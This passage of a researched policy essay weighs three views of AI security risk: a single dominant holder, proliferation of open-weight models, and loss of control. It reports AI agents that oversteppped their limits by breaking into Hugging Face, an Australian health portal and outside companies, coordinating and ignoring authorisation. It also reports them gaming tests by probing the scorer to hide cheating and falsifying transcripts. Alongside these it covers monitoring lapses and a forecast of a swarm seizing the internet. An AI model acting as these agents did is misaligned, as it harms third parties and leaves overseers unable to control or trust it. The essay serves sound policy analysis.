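Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that most of these obstacles are matters of cost. The attacker would have to:

- prevent the enemy from launching on warning
- destroy its submarines
- destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons

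Pimpale argues that tracking submarines and intercepting missiles from orbit are both physically possible, and that their high cost has protected everyone so far. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader in AI could then afford satellites that track submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and Pimpale thinks a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

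Pimpale's numbers do not quite support this. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence loses. Defence wins if the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, which is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut only makes the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and the attacker can still add cheap decoys. Pimpale also gives the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21 or 22% on overheads such as finance and legal work. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require far cheaper factory work and parts. Some parts may become far cheaper, since an instrument that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars of hardware.

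Another reply challenges the sceptics' assumption that rivals will have time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that technology has always advanced slowly enough for states to protect their nuclear forces, but that AI could now put one state decades ahead before the others adjust. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani partly agree, accepting that very fast progress could open dangerous windows of vulnerability.

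However, the leader could not easily combine speed with cheap hardware. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors going up and would have years to react. A sudden breakthrough would surprise them, but the leader would not yet have built anything with it. A cyberattack on nuclear command networks avoids both problems because it needs little construction. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way AI might weaken a rival's command and control, but he thinks it might only buy time, because the rival's submarines and launchers would remain.

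Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives a defence ministry nothing to measure. Fearon's arguments are better evidence about the systems that governments can foresee, and against those the nuclear deterrent looks safe. The leader in AI can still cause a war by convincing a rival that the deterrent isn't safe. States that fear for their deterrent may build more weapons and keep them ready to launch at shorter notice long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike.

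### Racing, and the size of the American lead

If one holder of advanced AI could dominate the rest, it seems to follow that one's own country should get it first. Aschenbrenner (2024) made this case in an influential essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, arguing that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, because the United States could slow down when needed and still be ahead.

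*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also count against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, then rivals have strong reason to fight before they lose the race. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in racing: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of what it built. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government willing to use its lead to work on safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

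They also doubt that China is racing, at least in public, and think that secrecy and technology controls are not yet as strict as they were in the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. RAND has nevertheless begun to rehearse AGI crises, including the Two Moonshots scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). AI companies encourage the idea of a contest. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and as an American AI company it stands to gain from that policy.

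Current estimates put the leading Chinese models some months behind the leading American ones. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, in a RAND newsletter, described the gap as only months and the American lead as fragile. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still trail by some months, which fits the Singapore Consensus estimate of 3 to 12 months for open-weight models. There is no single agreed figure, and the gap differs from one skill to another. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so a comparison of public models may miss part of the gap. Such a comparison also leaves out how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

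A six-month lead is far from a decisive strategic advantage today. At the ordinary pace of research, six months is about one generation of models, and rivals have repeatedly closed gaps of that size. If AI takes over the research, a six-month lead could amount to five years of progress at the ordinary pace, even though the published estimate of the gap might still be six months.

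## The view that spread to many holders is the main danger

People who think the main danger is the spread of advanced AI to many holders treat it as a proliferation problem, much as governments treat nuclear material and nerve gas. They worry less about who gets a capability first than about who eventually gets it. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months, anyone with enough hardware will be able to do in about six months what the best closed model does today.

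### Expert skills for people who lack them

In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the cult had only limited expertise, and think a similar group with AI's help could do far worse. They report that by early 2025, some leading systems without biological safeguards had outscored experts on many virology tests. A pathogen multiplies after release, so even a small group could start a very large outbreak.

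The good intentions of the company that built a model offer little protection once it publishes the weights. Users can then remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the company cannot take the model back. The users' intentions now matter most, and a few malicious users among many thousands are enough to pose a threat. Governments cannot easily deter such people. Hendrycks and colleagues think that superpowers can restrain one another's intent by threatening sabotage, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit terrorists' capability instead.

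The argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of work by the research firm RedMonk, critics object that making biological or nuclear weapons is far harder in practice than attacking software. Breaking into a network mostly requires a computer, while making a biological weapon also requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill. A model's score on a virology test does not show how much it would help with these. The best evidence for this view so far therefore comes from cyberattacks, although its worst-case scenarios are biological.

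### Control of chips, weights and access

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. This means controlling the chips that run AI, the weights of dangerous models, and access to the models that companies offer as a service.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, helped by tamper-evident cameras. Some controls could be built into the chips. A chip can time signals from several known places to work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to tell which country it is in, so it could shut down if smugglers had moved it. It could also stop working unless its supplier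 periodically renewed its permission. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

They aim to protect model weights only from terrorists and disloyal employees. They do not think companies can keep weights from the most capable states without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. They consider publishing weights a greater danger than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make biological weapons. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

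A company that keeps a model on its own servers can control who uses it and for what. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest blocking dangerous requests and checking users' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get answers that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards. If someone used a model to help build a weapon of mass destruction, the law would presume the model's developer partly responsible.

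The comparison with uranium works best for chips, because few companies can make them, inspectors can count them, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Controls on chips seem to have some effect. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

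The comparison is much weaker for a finished model. A state that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, but a company that publishes a model's weights keeps its own copy, and everyone who downloads them gets another. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip controls might stop a terrorist group from building a frontier model, but they would not reliably stop it from running one that someone else had published, though they would limit how many instances it could run.

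A model's capabilities can also spread through ordinary use. In a practice called distillation, a company pays to use a rival's better model and trains its own model on the answers. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation can only delay the spread of dangerous models, and they want governments to use the delay to make infrastructure more resilient and stockpile protective equipment. By that standard, a control that holds back a dangerous model for a year can be worthwhile even if the model eventually leaks.

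### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

In July 2026, hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the Israeli cybersecurity firm Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files and described the operation in a blog post on 12 August. The campaign ran for four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. By Dream's account, they then scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

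Dream counted eight AI agents used by the attackers, not eight models as TechRadar wrote, and all eight could have been instances of one model. Dream could not determine which model they ran on. The software that organised the agents was free for anyone to download, which supports the proliferation argument. But the model itself may have been a closed one whose safeguards the attackers had bypassed, so the case is weak evidence about how much open weights add to the danger.

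The attribution to China is tentative. Dream named no group or country, but it reported that the operators communicated internally in Simplified Chinese and judged that a connection to China was highly probable. Language alone is weak evidence, since people outside China also use Simplified Chinese and an attacker can plant it. Even a proven connection to China would not show that the operators worked for its government.

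Dream did not name the victim either. The *Financial Times* identified it as Taiwan, citing a person familiar with the incident. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that overseas attackers had used both manual hacking and AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. The ministry did not mention China. It said investigators had determined the source of the attacks but did not disclose it, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

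The humans' role is also easy to understate. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that somebody still had to choose whom to attack. Dream itself wrote that a system like this takes "more work than 'just' running a model", because its builders must tune the agents carefully for the task. A beginner who downloads the same software would probably not get the same results. But if the builders share their finished system, the next user can skip most of that work.

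### Attacks since July

Other groups have used AI agents in similar ways since then. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group, attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Its agents ran mostly on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. CrowdStrike, the security firm that investigated, confirmed that the group had got inside and operated at nine of the organisations, so the larger number is a better measure of the group's reach than of its success.

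Some of the attackers are smaller. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a group that also relied mainly on DeepSeek's models and whose operator could send the agent instructions from a phone. Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that a single operator with 12 agents targeted organisations in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal seeking money used a team of agents to obtain thousands of login credentials.

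Vapor Panda fits the first view at least as well as this one, because it was already an established espionage group and AI let it attack more targets. The lone operator is closer to what proliferation experts fear. But none of these cases shows a complete beginner doing what only a major power could do before. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated another campaign in which a DeepSeek agent found targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from manual hacking.

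Attackers do not need open weights. In a September 2025 espionage campaign, hackers used Claude Code, a closed tool, against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic, which runs the model behind the tool, detected the campaign. A developer has no such chance to detect misuse when attackers run its open-weight model on their own machines.

### The case for many holders

Open-weight models are just as available to defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. To find out what the agent had done, staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried frontier models from American companies, according to Fortune (2026), but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The records contained real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

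Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the records left the company. Platformer adds that the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. The limits were meant to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, but they also kept them from Hugging Face, the victim in this case.

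Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but it did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Better access rules might have solved much of the problem, since Hendrycks and colleagues would let companies lift some safeguards for verified customers, and a security team could register in advance. But the team would still have to send its secrets to another company and could lose access at any time. In June 2026, according to AI Central, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its most capable models worldwide, and lifted the order after eighteen days. People who fear proliferation want governments to have that power, but a foreign hospital that depends on one of these models has reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

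Supporters of open weights also fear a monopoly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from limits on open ones, while a chipmaker such as Nvidia gains when more people run their own models. The monopoly argument is still a serious answer to those who fear a single dominant holder, because a leader has less power over rivals who can run something nearly as good. The argument is weaker if the leader pulls far ahead.

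Open weights also allow independent scrutiny. Outside researchers can examine a published model's inner workings and repeat tests on the same version for years without the developer's permission. With a closed model, they depend on whatever access the company grants, and the company may change or withdraw the model before they finish.

Whether these benefits outweigh the danger depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws attackers find. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a technology should spread freely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. Browsers such as Chrome receive frequent updates, so a model that finds their flaws may well make users safer. Power and water systems can go without repairs for years because the operators cannot interrupt service or the supplier has gone out of business. A new virus would probably spread faster than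 scientists could develop treatments. It would be sensible to publish a model good at finding browser flaws and hold back one good at designing viruses, but a general-purpose model may be good at both.

### How far open-weight models trail

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, now has the best overall score of any open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag behind closed models by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.3 leads open-weight models on cyber skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

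| Open-weight model | Country | What the test measures | Lag behind public closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | General ability | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | General ability | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

DeepSeek's models matter too, because attackers keep using them. Estimates of the general lag vary. Mozilla put it at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Chip controls and measures against distillation may stretch the Chinese lag to nine months.

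People worried about proliferation see the lag between closed and downloadable models as a warning period. Once a closed model shows a dangerous skill, governments and companies have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download one with the same skill. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. The proliferation view suggests that the lead should be long enough to repair what the new skill threatens. Six months is long enough to update a browser, but not to replace the control systems of a power grid.

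The United States cannot gain that time by restricting only its own companies, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In late July 2026, days after Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. Such a ban would have kept Hugging Face from using the model it turned to, while attackers abroad could have continued to use it.

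A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would need China's agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could see the need for one, since terrorists threaten it too, and they note that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. But the Chinese government also funds open-weight developers as part of its bid to lead the world in AI. China would probably give up less by agreeing not to publish models that can design pathogens than by restricting open weights in general, so the narrower agreement seems easier to reach.

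## The view that systems nobody controls are the main danger

Those who consider loss of control the main danger think an AI system could itself become the threat actor, even if everyone involved means well. A ban on publishing dangerous models would restrain people who might misuse them, but it would do little to prevent harm from a model that nobody is misusing.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, make this case in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They cite research in which large models deceived their overseers, were more persuasive than humans, and showed some potential to copy themselves to other computers. They argue that a system combining such abilities with the speed of software could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile state. Existing plans do not cover such a threat because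 defence planners have always assumed that adversaries are people.

### What deterrence needs from an adversary

Deterrence works on an adversary that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. Generous and colleagues think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to weigh consequences in that way. They warn that sanctions, legal liability and even force might stop working once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. The AI would have no exports to block, and bombing one data centre would leave the copies elsewhere running. Negotiation would also be difficult, because a treaty partner has to be able to keep its promises, and nobody could be sure that a promise from one instance bound the thousands of others.

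However, this argument applies fully only when nobody can stop the system. While a company still runs it, a government can fine or sue the company, or order it to switch the system off. Generous and colleagues accept that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, but they want the government to prepare for one. They propose studying rogue AI on computers with no outside connection, no longer training models on the methods that defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and having teams and equipment ready in advance. RAND has rehearsed such a crisis in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. These preparations are more like preparing for an epidemic than for a war, because the aim is to detect a rogue system early and contain it.

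### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, explains that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. The test requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

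| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 to 8 July | OpenAI repairs the affected service after an outage, erasing the message board as a side effect, and restarts its tests; the agents build a new board |
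| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 and 12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off, and agents turn back to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face |
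| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. According to Fortune (2026), the company only learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but nobody had applied such monitoring to these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

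The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

Accounts put the number of agents at about 700 or about 1,200, depending on what they count. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for the safety group Redwood Research, gives the same figures. Both are small compared with the tens of thousands of agents that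 OpenAI had launched. They count instances, most of which ran on a single unreleased model.

On the board, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, with some looking for credentials and others searching for weaknesses or coordinating the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their allotted effort and pressed them to run experiments that would give the group useful information but might make them fail their own tasks. The agents had signals for pausing or vetoing an action, but they sometimes ignored these signals and interfered with each other's work.

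### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without doing the hacking. But some had read the paper that describes the test and expected the automated scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

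This complicates the argument about deterrence. The agents went to great lengths to avoid a failing score, so they did respond to the prospect of a penalty. But they responded by trying to hide the cheating rather than stopping. Only OpenAI controlled the score. Hugging Face had no comparable way to influence the agents, and a foreign government would not have had one either.

Agents often noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful and tended to help their peers. One agent stopped because it lacked authorisation, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that 533 agents were already active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined.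 Experiments have also found teams of agents acting less safely than single agents.

OpenAI did not intend the attack, so Singer's formula would put the threat to Hugging Face at zero during the week it happened. OpenAI's decisions still helped to cause it. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the testing system for ways to cheat became more common, and the training reinforced them. OpenAI also found that its normal product settings could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but laboratories often test new models without the usual safeguards to find out what they can do.

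The breach also shows how easily a victim could blame the wrong party. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. If the target had been a power company during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might have spent those four days suspecting China. Even the developer's records may not show who was responsible, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations it found were small tests, and the agents said they meant to trick the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated alterations.

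### Tests that were open to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model told to break into fictional targets broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they had been given it through a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, so no escape was involved.

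| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of its data, over four runs | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
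| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in what the models try to do. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but the evidence supports much of it. It is weakest for Opus 4.7, because the mistaken instruction explains why that model started the attack but not why it continued after recognising a real company. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The newest model behaved best, which may mean that better models are safer in this respect, although Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

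Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some break-ins, and the victims may not notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected the intrusion. An average also does not show how much the circumstances matter. Nearly all the established agents on OpenAI's message board joined an attack once it was under way.

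Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A mistaken instruction cannot explain a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

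*Australia probes OpenAI over AI agent health site breach*, published by The Paypers, reports that incidents involving agents from Meta and Google have also come to light. Adding every laboratory's cases together would be misleading because their causes may differ. Better checks on a test might have prevented the harm if the test was open to the internet by mistake. If an agent worked around a restriction, the developer also has to change the model or build a stronger barrier. A government that knows only that an agent reached an outside system cannot tell which of these happened.

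### Australia's investigation

OpenAI kept searching its records after the August report. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face remains the most severe case the company has found, and the notifications do not mean that its agents had carried out 100 attacks like it. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* quotes OpenAI as saying that in some cases models had used internet access in unintended ways or lacked the ideal restrictions. The number may grow as the company searches about 50 petabytes of data.

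The Australian government was among those OpenAI contacted. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation when the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the restriction, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government believes that the agent reached no personal medical data. The case is in one respect more troubling than the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a hacking test, because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything.

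OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by email to a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agency took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity service. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. The investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

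The full extent of the intrusion is still uncertain. Albanese said that the agent might have breached three other government systems. But BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that officials described the agent's contact with three other sites as authorised access to public information. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that the intrusion might be linked to a German wiki on which agents left notes for later hacks. OpenAI has not said whether the two are connected. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of the wiki.

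Albanese could not threaten the agent, so he took the matter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and promised legal consequences. His government is considering both law enforcement and new legislation. OpenAI apologised on 29 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Pressure on a company can therefore still work when its agent misbehaves. But hacking laws usually require intent to gain access without permission, and it seems that nobody had that intent here. A law that held developers responsible for their agents' conduct regardless of intent would avoid this problem, but it would not help much if developers took months to report a breach and governments could not detect one themselves.

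### Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

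Security experts disagreed about the forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify, who thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, objected that Amodei did not show the steps from today's agents to such a takeover. Others thought a swarm could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

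Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, makes the most practical objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to keep going once it has infected its victims, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power. If it uses a company's model, the company can cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the chips. This limit works only if somebody notices the swarm. OpenAI's agents used OpenAI's own computers for more than a week in July before the company began to shut them down, and gained control of a research cluster during that time. A swarm that could keep stolen computing power for months would avoid Lee's limit, but no such case is known.

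The breach is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Its direct damage was small, and the agents were still mostly trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so that question remains open. One finding does support Amodei's concern. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Access is useful for almost any goal, so a more capable system might seek it even if its designers had given it a harmless task.

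Amodei's forecast covers about March to September 2027, but the warning has already affected how officials interpret accidents. After a series of technology outages in November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed industry contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin also said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies have since pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Officials can easily suspect an AI system that has no known holder or stated aims, and they will find it hard to rule one out, so a government needs to decide in advance what would count as evidence of one.

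### Washington and Beijing

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the three stages in which Amodei wants AI companies to slow down. Independent evaluators would first work inside the companies, then laboratories in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some coordination with China. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". By this reasoning, a slowdown could give a rival the lead, and the rival is a greater danger than the technology.

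In a post on X in August 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed predictions of doom. He argued that they had assumed one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, whereas the leading models remained close in ability. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that whoever holds one model will dominate, but not to the fear of losing control, because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face did not need to be far ahead of its rivals. If several companies have models of similar ability, the same thing could happen at any of them.

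Trump's argument has a similar weakness, since winning a race to build a system is worth much less if the winner cannot control it. His concern about rivals is still serious. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the American lead would shrink and the world would be just as exposed to an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The case for slowing down therefore depends partly on whether China sees the same danger.

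The first Chinese response, in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. In November 2026, however, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and a government can fear loss of control while still suspecting American motives. But the essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing would dismiss a proposal to prevent loss of control because it did not believe in the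 danger.

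## Whether one system or many is the greater threat

Fear of a single dominant holder and fear of proliferation lead to opposite advice. If a government keeps the best models inside two or three trusted companies, fewer people can misuse them, but one of those companies, or the state that controls it, comes closer to a decisive strategic advantage. Open-weight release makes such an advantage less likely but lets more people misuse the models. A government therefore has to judge which danger is worse before it can tell whether fewer holders would make it safer.

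| | One holder far ahead | Many holders |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Its data centres are easy to find, but its system's abilities are hard to judge | A few rented machines are hard to find, though frequent attacks reveal the methods |
| Attribution | Easy if nobody else could have done it | Hard, because thousands of holders could have |
| Deterrence | It has an address and much to lose, but may be strong enough to ignore threats | Works on states and companies, and poorly on anonymous groups |
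| Ability to shut down | One order is enough if the holder obeys, and a refusal could mean war | No single order reaches everyone, but each holder is weak |
| Worst outcome | Permanent rule by the holder, or by a system it no longer controls | Repeated disasters, perhaps including an engineered pandemic |

A single AI system is easier to find, blame and switch off than many, as long as it is weaker than the governments watching it. Once it is far stronger than they are, knowing it was responsible matters much less because nobody can do much about it.

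Even when many actors hold advanced AI systems, tracing an incident to those responsible is manageable if the holders are law-abiding. In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety evaluation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* names the company involved, Trajectory Labs, and reports that the agents reached no private data. A criminal running an open-weight model on hijacked machines would have left much less evidence of who was responsible.

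### The arithmetic of many holders

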